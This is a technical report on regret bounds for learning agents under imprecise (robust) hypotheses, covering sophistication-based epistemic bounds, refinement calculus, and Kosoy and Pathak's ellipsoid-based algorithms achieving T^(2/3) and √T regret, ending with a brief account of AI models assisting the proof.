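| 1,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁵⁰ |

With a factor of 1,000 and α = 1/2, an agent that makes one decision per second needs 317 years to reach the guaranteed level. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound rules out nothing for the first million rounds, because it allows a loss of one full point per round.

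A factor of 1,000 is not pessimistic. In one of the simplest problems that Kosoy and Pathak's learner can handle, an agent picks a point in a disc and receives a reward between −1 and 1, whose average is an unknown linear function of the point. With its explicit constants, their bound guarantees an average regret below 0.01 only after about 5 × 10¹⁵ rounds. For about the first 25 billion rounds, the bound is above 2 points per round, which is the most any agent can lose. By comparison, the bound for the UCB algorithm with two actions falls below 0.01 after about 22 million rounds.

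These figures describe what the proof guarantees, and the program may well learn much faster. But anyone relying only on the guarantee has to wait that long. A useful specification would therefore state P and α as numbers, along with the horizon and the regret its users can tolerate.

### The password game

The password terminal from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, described earlier, puts one attractive bound out of reach even for an agent with unlimited computing power. In a bandit, regret can scale with the square root of the amount of information that the agent has to learn. The analogous hope for richer environments is a bound of the form

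R_T ≤ poly(K, D) · T^(1−α).

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment. D is the environment's diameter, the longest expected time that an agent that knows the environment needs to get from one state to another. The diameter has to appear because an environment with a very large diameter is close to having a trap.

With an n-bit password, K is little more than n. D is at most about 2n, since an agent that knows the password can finish the current attempt and then type the right digits. The agent earns 1 per step while the correct password is on the screen and 0 otherwise. The password can stay on the screen indefinitely.

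Let n be 40, and suppose the proposed bound is K · D · √T, or roughly 3,200√T. Over 10¹² steps, this permits a regret of about 3.2 billion. In that time the agent can make at most 25 billion attempts, which cover 2.3% of the 1.1 trillion possible passwords, so for most passwords it earns nothing and its regret is close to 10¹². Another polynomial would fail in the same way for a longer password.

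Even the best possible agent thus resembles the delayed learner, achieving nothing until after about 2ⁿ attempts. The delayed learner is waiting until a calculation fits within its compute budget, whereas this agent is delayed because each failed attempt rules out only one candidate.

### Separating structure from randomness

Kosoy's proposed repair starts from the fact that regret depends on which uncertainty we treat as ignorance and which as chance. Suppose we describe the terminal by 2ⁿ hypotheses, one for each password. The agent is then compared with somebody who knows the password, and its regret is enormous. If we instead use a single hypothesis in which chance picks the password at the start, the agent is compared with somebody who knows only that, and it has no regret if it tries the passwords one after another. The agent's behaviour and rewards are the same in both cases. Kosoy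 calls the uncertainty that counts towards regret epistemic and the rest aleatoric, and uses "epistemic regret bounds" for guarantees that separate the two correctly.

Kosoy draws this distinction using sophistication, a concept from algorithmic statistics. An object can be described by a program that halts on every input, together with an input from which that program produces the object. The object's sophistication is the length of the shortest such program, counting only pairs whose total length is within a few bits of the shortest possible description. The program then contains the object's structure, with whatever is random left to the input. In the password game, the program contains the rules of the terminal and the input is the password, so sophistication hardly changes as the password gets longer, while K grows with every bit.

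*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a hoped-for regret bound that would depend separately on two kinds of information, structure and random bits. The bound could grow polynomially with the amount of structure, but it has to grow exponentially with the number of random bits, since guessing n of them takes on the order of 2ⁿ attempts. If an environment had a 1,000-bit description with only ten random bits, those ten would contribute a factor of about a thousand. A bound exponential in the length of the whole description would include a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

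The repair is a research direction, not yet a theorem. One unsettled detail is how many extra bits to allow when splitting a description. For example, a string of 100 zeros has a description much shorter than 100 bits. But if the allowance is 100 bits, a program that just copies its input also qualifies, and the string counts as pure noise.

The same separation might help with computation. A pseudorandom generator expands a seed of, say, 100 bits into a long sequence that no efficient program should be able to distinguish from coin flips. The seed works like a password, because a program that knows it can predict the sequence. A few hundred observed bits are usually enough to determine the seed, but the obvious way to find it is to try 2¹⁰⁰ seeds. If an epistemic bound counted the seed as random information, a fast learner that never found it could still satisfy the bound.

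Efficient learners with the attractive kind of bound already exist for some restricted ways of describing the world. *Stringological Sequence Prediction I* presents fast algorithms for predicting a sequence, and bounds their mistakes in terms of the size of the sequence's shortest description in a simple language. One such language consists of straight-line programs, in which each instruction either writes a symbol or joins two earlier results. Thirty instructions can describe a repeating sequence of 268 million symbols. Prediction is also easier than the password game, because the predictor sees the correct symbol after every guess.

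## How a program can refine a regret bound

For any one problem, a regret criterion divides policies into those whose regret stays within the bound and those whose regret doesn't. Write Spec(H, B) for the set of policies that satisfy

R_T ≤ B(T) for every horizon T, every hypothesis in H, and every adversary which that hypothesis allows.

A program refines the criterion if its policy is in Spec(H, B) and it keeps to the time limit. The time limit is a separate condition because two programs can have the same policy even if one takes a second to choose each action and the other takes a century. This formulation of regret bounds in terms of program refinement is original to this report.

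Adding hypotheses to H or lowering B makes the specification stricter. If H′ contains H and B′ is never above B, then every policy in Spec(H′, B′) is also in Spec(H, B), so a proof that a program refines the stricter specification also covers the looser one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound B(T) = T admits every policy. No policy can keep regret below T/2 in both of the earlier trap environments, so a specification that requires this is empty. Other specifications can be satisfied, but not by any efficient program.

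### What the refinement calculus contributes

Ralph-Johan Back and Carroll Morgan developed the refinement calculus to turn a specification into code through small steps that each preserve correctness. It treats specifications and programs as the same kind of object, so a half-finished design can mix the two. A specification may contain a "demonic choice" between programs S and T, which leaves open which one will run. The laws in *Calculating modules in contextual logic program refinement* let a programmer implement that choice with either one. The calculus also has a program called magic, which refines every other program but can't be implemented. A regret criterion that no agent can satisfy is the equivalent of magic.

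Demonic choice also applies to whole policies. If two policies are both in Spec(H, B), a program may run either of them. It may also toss a coin at the start to decide which to run, because its expected regret is then the average of the two policies' expected regrets.

The program may not switch between policies partway. In the earlier example, A succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, B succeeds with probability 0.5, and the specification permits a regret of 50 over 1,000 rounds. One policy plays A for the first 500 rounds and then B, and another plays them in the reverse order. Each has a regret of at most 50. But a program that follows the first policy for 500 rounds and then switches to the second plays A in every round, and its regret can reach 100.

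Refining a regret bound is awkward because probabilistic refinement usually compares programs state by state. *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs* (McIver and Morgan, 2020) treats a program as a map from each starting state to a set of probability distributions over final states. One example is a "capricious" coin, which lands each way with probability at least 1/3. Its set of distributions, in which heads has any probability from 1/3 to 2/3, is a credal set. *Probabilistic Rely-guarantee Calculus* (2014) uses the same model and orders programs by pointwise inclusion, meaning that from every starting state, the refined program's distributions must all be among the original's.

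No list of permitted actions for each round can express the regret bound of 50. For any given round, some compliant policy plays A, so the list would have to permit A in every round. A program can instead keep a counter and follow the rule "play A only if you have played it fewer than 500 times". A programmer can check this rule one round at a time, and every program that follows it meets the bound. The rule is stricter than necessary, since it excludes a program that tosses a coin once and then plays either A forever or B forever, even though that program's expected regret is at most 50.

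McIver and Morgan judge a program by its worst case, as if a demon made every choice the program leaves open. How much damage the demon can do depends on when it moves. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability p, the demon sets a second coin, and we want the two to match. They never match if the demon moves after the toss, but they match with probability min(p, 1 − p) if it moves first. The adversary in a robust bandit is between these two cases, because it picks a distribution after learning the agent's action but before learning the outcome.

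However, the demon and the adversary stand for different things. The demon's choices are those a specification leaves the programmer free to make, while the adversary's are whatever a hypothesis leaves open about the world, which no programmer can settle by writing code.

### Refining the hypothesis instead

Refining a hypothesis h to h′ narrows the adversary's choices, so every action guarantees at least as much reward under h′ as under h. This is close to McIver and Morgan's definition of refinement, under which a refined program keeps every functional property of the original. *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (2010) defines relations with a similar purpose for probabilistic games, where a player's guarantees depend on what the other players can do.

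What passes from h to h′ is a floor on reward. A policy whose regret under h is at most R earns at least T·V(h) − R in expectation against every adversary that h allows, and those include all the adversaries that h′ allows. But its regret under h′ has a weaker limit:

regret under h′ ≤ R + T·(V(h′) − V(h)).

Suppose h is the hypothesis from the example, and h′ narrows A's chance of success to between 0.8 and 0.9. The value rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Always playing B has no regret under h but a regret of 0.3 per round under h′. The program and its rewards haven't changed, but the agent is now compared with one that knows more. The table gives the largest possible regret over 1,000 rounds.

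| Policy | Under h: A in [0.4, 0.9] | Under h′: A in [0.8, 0.9] |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0 | 300 |
| Always A | 100 | 0 |
| A until it has failed ten more times than it has succeeded, then always B | at most 5 | less than 0.001 |

A specification for h alone neither implies nor follows from a specification for h′ alone, because always playing B can satisfy one and fail the other, and always playing A can do the reverse.

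Kosoy has pointed out that a hypothesis and its refinement can both be true even when no policy is optimal for both. That happens here whenever A's real chance of success stays between 0.8 and 0.9. An optimal policy for h′ must choose A in the first round. But h allows an adversary that holds A's chance at 0.4. The agent then loses 0.1 in that round and cannot recover it, because no later round is worth more than 0.5 on average.

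A policy can still have low regret under both hypotheses, as the last row of the table shows. While that policy plays A, its successes are never more than five below half the number of rounds, and after the switch it earns 0.5 per round. Its regret under h is therefore at most 5. Under h′, A succeeds at least four times as often as it fails, so the chance that failures ever get ten ahead is at most (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. A designer who wants good performance under both hypotheses must put both in H.

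A vague hypothesis can also leave too many policies acceptable. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent loses 1 for each bad observation and 0.1 each time it plays action b, while good observations and action a carry no loss. The agent assumes that anything can happen, so in the worst case every observation is bad. Always playing a is then optimal, but so is playing b after each good observation and a otherwise, because no good observation ever comes. If observations are in fact always good, the second policy loses 0.1 per round and the first loses nothing. If the first observation is good and later ones are good only when the agent has just played b, the second policy still loses 0.1 per round, but the first loses nearly 1 per round on average. A regret bound for the vague hypothesis alone doesn't distinguish between the two policies.

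Control engineers use a guarantee similar to the reward floor. Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2016) compute a control strategy on a simplified model and then refine it into a strategy for the detailed one. The guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much the two models' transition probabilities and outputs can differ.

### An error in choosing the best action

Real programs make approximations, so it matters how much error a regret bound allows. Kosoy and Pathak's learner scores every action and plays the one with the highest score. A program with finite precision may be unable to find the exact maximum, so Kosoy and Pathak let the learner play any action whose score is within κ of the maximum.

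The proof uses the maximization in only one step, which shows that the chosen action's score is not far below V. An error of κ in the maximization weakens that step by κ, so the regret bound rises by at most κ per round, or Tκ in total. With κ = 1/T, the total increase is at most 1 for any horizon T. The extra precision adds little running time, because running time depends on the number of digits in κ. For a million rounds, κ needs about 20 binary digits.

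The near-best action can be far from the best one. If actions are points in a disc, two points on opposite sides may have almost equal scores. The approximate program might then choose the point opposite the exact program's choice, get different outcomes, and never again choose the same action as the exact program. The bound still rises by only 1, because the proof applies to whatever history the program produces.

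This tolerance covers only the choice of action. The proof assumes that the program updates its summary of past outcomes correctly, and Kosoy and Pathak have it store that summary as exact fractions. Allowing errors in the summary would require a separate argument.

### An error in copying a reference policy

Another way to build a compliant program is to copy a policy that already has a proven bound. The natural measure of the copying error is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. With only two actions, if the original policy takes action A with probability 0.5 and the copy takes it with probability 0.6, the distance is 0.1. Suppose the distance is at most δ after every possible history.

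Now imagine the two policies playing against the same adversary, with their random choices linked so that they agree as often as possible. In each round, the chance that they part for the first time is at most δ, so the chance that they have parted by round t is at most tδ. An appendix to *Traq* (2025), a work on the cost of running programs on quantum computers, has the general rule: when randomized steps run in sequence, their total variation distances at most add up. Once the policies have parted, the copy can fall behind by at most 1 per round if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Its expected loss is therefore at most

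δ + 2δ + … + Tδ = δT(T + 1)/2, or about δT²/2.

Over a million rounds, the extra loss is about 5 × 10¹¹ times δ. To keep it below 1,000, or 0.001 per round, δ has to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

*Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) shows that when systems match to within δ over their first n steps, the error in the probabilistic properties the paper covers grows only in proportion to nδ. The calculation above has a second factor of T because reward accumulates, so an early divergence can reduce the reward in every later round.

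A trap in the reference policy is enough to cause such a loss, even if the world has no traps. Suppose B always earns 1 and A always earns 0. The reference policy plays B unless it has played A before, in which case it plays A forever. It never plays A, so its regret is zero. A copy that plays A by mistake with probability one in a million per round, and otherwise follows the reference policy, loses about 368,000 points on average over a million rounds. The regret bound doesn't exclude this reference policy because the bound depends only on histories that the policy itself can produce.

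If the reference policy had been "always play B, whatever has happened", the same slips would have lost one point in total, and an error of up to one in a thousand would have kept the loss within 1,000. Anyone copying a policy should therefore check how it behaves after actions it would never take itself.

When imperfect randomness is the only source of error, even 2 × 10⁻⁹ is easy to achieve. McIver and Morgan derive a program that uses a fair coin to make a choice with any given probability. To play A with probability 1/3 and B otherwise, for example, the program tosses the coin and plays B if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the program tosses again, playing A on heads and starting over on tails. This takes two tosses on average and gives exactly the right probabilities, but no fixed number of tosses is always enough. A program with a strict time limit could play B if it is still undecided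 after 29 tosses. The chance of that is 2⁻²⁹, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, so over a million rounds the extra loss is below 1,000 even by the quadratic estimate.

### Why a program need not match any reference

Copying a good policy closely enough is thus sufficient but not necessary for low regret. If that policy is deterministic, a copy that picks a different action after some history is at distance 1 from it there, the largest possible. Kosoy and Pathak's approximate program can be at distance 1 from the exact version in round after round, yet its regret bound is only 1 higher.

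Two quite different learners for the same class both refine a regret bound that grows as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. With a horizon T of a million rounds, the simpler learner plays each action for 10,000 rounds before it reconsiders, while the better one may reconsider after a single round.

Formal methods has one-directional relations that require less than a full match. In the ε-simulation of *Computing Distances between Probabilistic Automata* (2011), one system must match every move of the other to within ε, but it may have additional moves. This suits a specification that permits several behaviours. However, ε-simulation still compares systems move by move, while a regret bound limits only the total regret.

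Cryptographers relax matching in a different way, by limiting the computing time of the observer who compares the two systems. In *Compositional Security for Task-PIOAs*, Canetti, Cheung and colleagues let one system implement another if the difference in what such an observer reports is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the system's security parameter grows. A negligible error stays negligible when multiplied by a polynomial, so a factor like T² does no harm when T is polynomial. *Extracting and Verifying Cryptographic Models from C Protocol Code by Symbolic Execution* (2011) applies a related idea to real software, using a simulation relation that preserves security with polynomial overhead.

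An agent could use this to replace its coin tosses with a pseudorandom generator if the regret criterion were weakened to cover only efficient adversaries. If the replacement noticeably raised the agent's regret against such an adversary, anyone could tell the generator from real coins by simulating the game and adding up the rewards. A good generator makes telling them apart infeasible. But the actual criterion puts no limit on the adversary's computing power, and an unlimited adversary could work out the generator's seed and predict all the agent's future choices.

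### Building a low-regret agent from parts

Agents usually contain other algorithms, such as an internal search that proposes actions. It would be convenient if low regret in the search guaranteed low regret in the agent.

Kosoy and Pathak derive a guarantee for their whole learner from a guarantee for one of its parts. To find an action with a high score, the learner calls an optimization algorithm by Daniel Bienstock, whose answer may violate each constraint by up to ε and miss the best value by up to ε. A repair step turns this answer into a permitted action whose score is within κ of the maximum. Over T rounds, this error adds at most Tκ to the regret bound. In the earlier problem of choosing a point in a disc, with a million rounds and κ at one in a million, their formula sets ε at about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. An ε this small is computationally feasible because the solver's running time depends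 on the number of digits in ε.

Any other solver that always gets within κ could take its place, and the regret proof would not change. McIver and Morgan treat this independence as the main advantage of working by refinement. Partway through one derivation, they find a step too loose to guarantee that a loop ends, so they tighten it. The tightened step refines the old one, so they don't have to reprove the properties they had already established.

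The same reasoning extends to many parts. Canetti and colleagues consider a system of b components and replace them one at a time with approximate versions. If each replacement changes an observer's report by at most ε, all of them together change it by at most bε. For example, a thousand components with errors of 10⁻⁹ each give a total error of at most 10⁻⁶. This bound requires each component's guarantee to hold in every environment up to a certain size, because a component's environment includes all the other components.

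A regret bound on the search is weaker than a bound on the error in each call, because it limits only the total error over many calls. Suppose an agent divides about a million rounds into 20 stretches of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, and calls its search once per stretch to choose the action for the whole stretch. The search is perfect in the first 19 calls, but in the last it picks an action that earns 0.5 points per round less than the best one. Its average error is 0.025 per call. But the last stretch has 524,288 rounds, so the agent loses about 262,000 points, or a quarter of a point per round averaged over all the rounds.

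Kosoy and Pathak's learner keeps the same action for a whole block of rounds, so they require an error of at most κ in every call to the search. A regret bound for the search would be enough if it weighted each call's error by the number of rounds that depend on that call, and measured the error in the agent's reward. A search that maximizes its own score well can still choose bad actions if high scores don't correspond to high rewards.

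An agent can do badly even when each of its components has zero regret under its own hypothesis. Suppose an agent has two components that each choose "safe" or "bold" in every round. A component that plays safe earns 0.5 whatever the other does. A component that plays bold earns 1 if the other is also bold, and 0 otherwise. The agent's reward is the average of the two. If each component's hypothesis is that the other can do anything, the hypothesis has a value of 0.5 per round, and always playing safe has zero regret. If both components always play safe, the agent earns 0.5 per round. A designer who controlled both would make them play bold and earn 1 per round, so by that standard the agent has a regret of 500 over 1,000 rounds.

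Both components' hypotheses are true, but they leave out that the other component is part of the same agent. If one component knew that its partner always plays bold, its new hypothesis would refine the old one, and the value would rise from 0.5 to 1. Playing safe would still earn the guaranteed 0.5, but it would no longer have zero regret.

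## A learner that meets the criterion in polynomial time

The regret criterion requires both low regret and a fast program. Researchers achieved low regret for robust bandits about two years before they achieved both.

### Low regret without a time limit

Kosoy's thesis gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights anew each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The reward is minus the total time drivers wait at red lights. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the city doesn't know that number. How they divide those trips between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and even the lights.

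Ordinary bandit theory needs a fixed distribution of outcomes for each setting of the lights, which does not exist here. Adversarial bandit theory drops that requirement, but with infinitely many actions it needs the reward to vary with the action in some regular way. This may fail here, because drivers may change route abruptly once a red light gets long enough. A robust hypothesis specifies only the stable relationship, which is that average beach trips plus average cinema trips equals some constant.

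It matters that this is an equation. Suppose there is no noise and each hypothesis is a list of d numbers that enter the equations linearly. The agent takes the hypothesis with the highest value among those it hasn't ruled out, and plays that hypothesis's best action. If the reward is at least that value, the agent has lost nothing, because the true hypothesis hasn't been ruled out and its value is no higher. If the reward is lower, the outcome gives a linear equation that the true hypothesis satisfies and the chosen one doesn't, so the remaining hypotheses lie in a space with at least one fewer dimension. The agent can therefore make at most d such mistakes.

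Inequalities are much harder to learn. Suppose each hypothesis h is a point on a sphere and guarantees a reward of at least h·x for each action x on the same sphere. The adversary can give a reward slightly below the maximum until the agent plays very close to h. Each trial then rules out only the hypotheses near the action just played, so the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Kosoy proves a similar result for a family of hypotheses that becomes a family of inequalities in the limit. In D dimensions, regret near that limit grows at least as fast as T^((D − 3)/(D − 1)), which is T^0.9 when D is 21.

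The thesis's algorithm, IUCB (for "imprecise UCB"), adapts the noise-free method to random outcomes. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses, takes the most optimistic one, and plays that hypothesis's best action again and again while averaging the outcomes. The average gets more precise with each round. IUCB stops when the average is precise enough to make the plausible set much thinner in some direction, discards the hypotheses that fit the average badly, and starts again. Its regret is at most

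(R/S) · Z² · W^(5/6) · √T,

up to logarithmic factors and a further term that hardly grows with T. Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W is the number of equations. S measures how far the credal sets stay from tangency to the set of possible outcomes, as in the disc example earlier. R is a generalized condition number, so it is large when small errors in the data can cause large errors in the estimated hypothesis.

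Most of these parameters are unavoidable, since Kosoy shows that any bound in the same terms has to grow at least linearly with Z, at least as fast as the cube root of R, and almost as fast as the square root of 1/S. It is unknown whether the bound also has to grow with W. The thesis does not analyze running time and lists it as a question for later work.

### Structured observations and reinforcement learning

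*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* extends the theory to cases where a whole plan counts as one action and everything the agent sees while carrying it out as one outcome. A household robot might use ordinary probabilities to predict how objects move, but credal sets to predict what the people around it do.

The method separates prediction from choice. In each round, an estimator predicts the outcome of every action. The agent then picks a random mix of actions that, for every hypothesis, either earns nearly the hypothesis's value if the predictions are right or is likely to expose a conflict between the predictions and the hypothesis. The decision-estimation coefficient of the hypothesis class measures how well the best mix can do this. If the coefficient shrinks as a power of the permitted conflict, and a good enough estimator exists, regret grows more slowly than T raised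 to some fixed power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve such a bound.

"Conflict" has a one-sided meaning here. If a hypothesis allows success probabilities from 0.4 to 0.9, a prediction of 0.7 doesn't conflict with it. This creates a problem that ordinary bandits don't have. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7, the actual reward is always 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is always too high but never conflicts with the hypothesis.

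The estimator deals with both kinds of error by simulating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits when the hypothesis is true and the predictions conflict with it. Another bettor profits when the predictions overstate the reward. The estimator sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor can therefore keep winning indefinitely, so neither kind of error can persist.

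For linear classes, this method improves the dependence on dimension from Z² to Z. It also covers tabular reinforcement learning, where the agent moves among a small set of states in repeated episodes of fixed length. With H steps per episode, s states, A actions and T episodes, the new bound is of order √(H²s³AT), whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With ten steps, ten states and ten actions, and rewards on the same scale, the new bound becomes smaller only after about 100 million episodes, ignoring hidden factors.

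The algorithm isn't computationally efficient because it uses too many bettors. To handle infinitely many hypotheses, the estimator uses a finite sample that comes close to all of them. In a favourable ten-dimensional case with a million rounds, the paper's upper bound on the sample size is about 10⁷⁹. The regret bound depends only on the logarithm of this number, about 182, but a program that updates each bettor separately would never finish the first round. The paper left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret in the tabular setting. Such an algorithm exists when the agent sees the opponent's action in each step, but this assumption is unnatural when the "opponent" stands for unknown features of the world.

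### Linear robust bandits

Kosoy and Pathak get a fast learner by giving up some of this generality. In their linear robust bandits, the action x and the outcome y are points in two balls, which may have any number of dimensions. The reward is linear, r(x, y) = a·x + b·y, with known coefficients a and b. A hypothesis consists of matrices B and C and a vector d, and it says that the mean outcome satisfies

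Cy + Bx + d = 0.

For each action, these equations define a flat slice of the outcome ball. The adversary may use any distribution whose mean lies in the slice. In Kosoy's thesis, the coefficients of y could be any continuous function of the action. Here they are fixed, so changing the action shifts the slice without tilting it.

The transversality condition uses a number S to keep every slice from being nearly tangent to the ball. If a point satisfies the equations but lies outside the ball, its distance from the ball must be at least S times its distance from the nearest allowed mean. For a line that passes at distance c from the centre of a disc of radius 1, the largest possible S is √(1 − c²), which is 1 when the line passes through the centre and 0.14 when c = 0.99.

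To illustrate the algorithms, let the action x be a number between −1 and 1, let the outcome (y₁, y₂) be a point in a disc of radius 1, and let the reward be y₁. The true hypothesis is that the mean outcome satisfies y₁ + y₂ = x. As with the beach and the cinema, this fixes the total but leaves the split open. If x = 1, the lowest mean reward the adversary can choose is 0, with the outcome at (0, 1). If x = 0 it is −0.71, and if x = −1 it is −1. The best action is therefore x = 1, and the hypothesis has value V = 0. The agent knows that some equation of this form holds but doesn't know which.

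### Algorithm 1: blocks of fixed length

The learner combines each action and outcome into one vector, w = (1, x, y). The equations then require w to lie in a linear subspace L. In the example, w has four coordinates and L has three dimensions. The learner must find L, or at least the part of L that the adversary uses.

Without noise, the learner could simply collect vectors. Each new one would either be a combination of earlier ones or reveal a new direction in L. With noise, almost every observation seems to point in a slightly new direction. Kosoy and Pathak therefore represent what the learner knows by an ellipsoid that is long in well-supported directions and thin in all others. A matrix M defines the ellipsoid through the quantity

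p(x, y) = wᵀM⁻¹w,

which measures how unfamiliar the combination of x and y is. The ellipsoid contains the vectors for which p is at most 1. At the start it is a ball of radius 1/√n, where n is the block length.

The learner repeats three steps:

1. For each action x, it treats an outcome y as possible if (1, x, y) lies in the ellipsoid. If some action has no possible outcomes, it chooses such an action. Otherwise it chooses the action whose worst possible outcome has the highest reward.
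2. It plays the chosen action for n rounds and averages the outcomes.
3. If the vector w for that average lies outside the ellipsoid, it replaces M by M + wwᵀ, which stretches the ellipsoid just far enough to include w. Otherwise it changes nothing.

We run this on the example with n = 10,000, ignoring noise. The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius 0.01, which is too small to contain any vector whose first coordinate is 1, so the learner can start with any x. Suppose it plays x = 1 and the average outcome is (0.6, 0.4). The ellipsoid becomes long and thin. No outcome is yet possible for x = −1, so suppose the learner plays that next and the average outcome is (−0.8, −0.2).

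The learner can now interpolate between the two averages, so for x = 0 it expects an outcome near (−0.1, 0.1), halfway between them. The action x = 1 looks best, with an expected reward of 0.6. But in the third block the adversary changes the split, and the average is (0.1, 0.9). The learner stretches the ellipsoid again. For x = 1 it now considers everything between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9) possible, with a worst reward of 0.1. This is still better than for any other action, so the learner has found the right one.

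The learner scored less than expected in the third block, but still more than V. It fell short of V only in the second block, by 0.8 points per round, or 8,000 points in total. If the adversary had never changed the split, the learner would neither have discovered nor needed the third direction of L.

### Where the rate T^(2/3) comes from

The average of n noisy outcomes typically differs from the average of their true means by about 1/√n. Every vector in the ellipsoid is therefore within 1/√n of the true subspace L, up to factors that depend on the dimensions and logarithmically on T.

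Kosoy and Pathak next show that an outcome close to L can't have a reward much below what the hypothesis guarantees. If an outcome w is at distance ε from L, its reward is at least v(x) − Gε, where G is proportional to 1 + 1/S. Transversality is needed because an outcome that nearly satisfies the equations is close to the slice's plane, but if the plane barely touches the ball, the nearest allowed mean could still be far away.

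Now consider a block that leaves the ellipsoid unchanged. Call an action's worst reward over its possible outcomes its score. Then

average reward in the block ≥ score of the chosen action ≥ score of the best action ≥ V − c/√n,

where c collects the factors above. The first step holds because the average outcome is inside the ellipsoid, so it is one of the outcomes over which the score takes the minimum. The second holds because the learner chose the highest score. The third holds because every outcome that the learner considers possible is close to L. The scores are optimistic, since the learner may not know yet how bad the outcomes can get, but a block with a disappointing reward has to produce an average outside the ellipsoid.

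The learner can do badly in every round of a block that changes the ellipsoid, so the block's regret may be as large as n times the range of the reward. Each such block more than doubles the determinant of M, whose square root is proportional to the ellipsoid's volume. All the vectors that the learner adds have bounded length, which limits how large the determinant can grow, so the number of these blocks is at most of order log n.

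Over T rounds there are at most T/n blocks of the first kind, each with a regret of about n/√n = √n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total is

n + T/√n.

The two terms are equal when n = T^(2/3), and then both are T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this gives 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds each, as the table shows.

| Block length n | Blocks that change the ellipsoid: n | Other blocks: T/√n | Total |
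|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

A regret of 20,000 would be 0.02 per round, but the hidden factors are large. For the example with four coordinates, the proof allows up to 123 changes to the ellipsoid. This is more than the number of blocks, so the full bound guarantees nothing at this horizon.

### Algorithm 2: ending a block early

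Algorithm 1 wastes most of the rounds in the blocks it learns from. In the example, the learner played x = −1 for 10,000 rounds, although a few would have shown that the rewards were poor. It had to continue with that action because an action's score doesn't account for outcomes outside the ellipsoid, so the learner can't relate what it is losing to what it has seen.

The second algorithm replaces the hard boundary with a penalty. The new score of an action is

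U(x) = the minimum, over all outcomes y in the ball, of r(x, y) + λ·p(x, y).

The learner counts familiar outcomes at almost their actual reward and gives unfamiliar ones a bonus of λp, which makes them less likely to lower an action's score. If every outcome of an action is unfamiliar, its score is high and the learner will try it, so the learner no longer needs to check for actions without possible outcomes.

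The learner plays the action with the highest score and recomputes the average outcome ȳ after every round. It ends the block as soon as n·p(x, ȳ) reaches 1, where n is now the number of rounds in the block so far. It then adds n·wwᵀ to M, so longer blocks count for more. If it always played the same action and saw the same outcome, its blocks would last 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and 20 of them would cover a million rounds. But a clearly new outcome can end a block after a few rounds.

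The proof starts from the same facts about noise and transversality. Together they give, for every action x′ and outcome y,

v(x′) − r(x′, y) ≤ c√p(x′, y),

with c again standing for factors that don't grow faster than a logarithm of T. For any p, c√p is at most λp + c²/(4λ), because the difference between the two is a square. Every action's score is therefore at least v(x′) − c²/(4λ). The chosen action x has the highest score, so its score is at least V − c²/(4λ). Since the score is a minimum over all outcomes, it follows that

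V − r(x, y) ≤ λ·p(x, y) + c²/(4λ) for every outcome y.

This inequality bounds the learner's loss by a quantity the learner can calculate. Applying it to the average outcome of a block of n rounds and multiplying by n gives a bound of λ·n·p + n·c²/(4λ) on the block's regret. The stopping rule keeps n·p from exceeding 4, even if the last outcome is extreme, so the first term is at most 4λ however long the block lasts. The second term adds a small amount, c²/(4λ), per round.

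The number of blocks is logarithmic in T, because each completed block at least doubles the determinant of M. The weight n is important for the accuracy of the ellipsoid. The squared noise in an average of n rounds is about 1/n, so multiplying it by n makes each block contribute about the same error, regardless of its length.

The blocks add up to about λ log T + T/λ. With λ = √T, both terms are of order √T up to logarithms. For a million rounds, λ is 1,000 and each term is 1,000 if we ignore the hidden factors, so the total is 2,000, compared with 20,000 for Algorithm 1.

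In the example, the proof shows that the learner completes at most 79 blocks over a million rounds and 118 over a billion. For a million rounds, one unfinished block brings the total to 80, and each contributes up to 4λ, so the first term alone comes to 320,000. The 2,000 shows how the bound scales and is not a forecast. The algorithm doesn't use S or any of the constants in the proof.

### Why √T is the best possible rate

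Linear robust bandits include an older problem, the stochastic linear bandit, in which the agent sees only a reward whose mean is θ·x for some unknown vector θ. To express this as a robust bandit, let the outcome be the reward and the single equation be y = θ·x. Every slice is then a single point, and the value of the hypothesis is the highest mean reward. The adversary can still choose the shape of the reward distribution, including the one from the original problem. Any learner for the robust problem therefore also works for the original one, with the same regret.

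Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade showed in 2008 that every learner for the old problem has regret of order at least √T on some θ. This is roughly because a learner can't reliably detect a difference of 0.001 in mean reward from a million noisy observations, and losing 0.001 per round for a million rounds adds up to 1,000 points, or √T.

The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate with T but differ greatly in size. Kosoy's thesis quotes an explicit version of the lower bound for actions on tori. In the simplest case, a circle, regret is at least √T/2,304, which is 0.43 points over a million rounds.

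IUCB's regret grows only as log T when a positive gap separates the hypotheses, as it does for some families of zero-sum games. A stochastic linear bandit with a ball of actions has no such gap, because some actions are arbitrarily close to the best one.

### The part AI played

Kosoy and Pathak state that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved the rate from T^(2/3) to √T. They had worked on the problem for a few months, often brainstorming with GPT-5.6 and later GPT-6, and gave Astra their notes and observations. They proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly themselves, with some help finding relevant literature. Models also drafted the appendix proofs from the researchers' notes, over several rounds of feedback.

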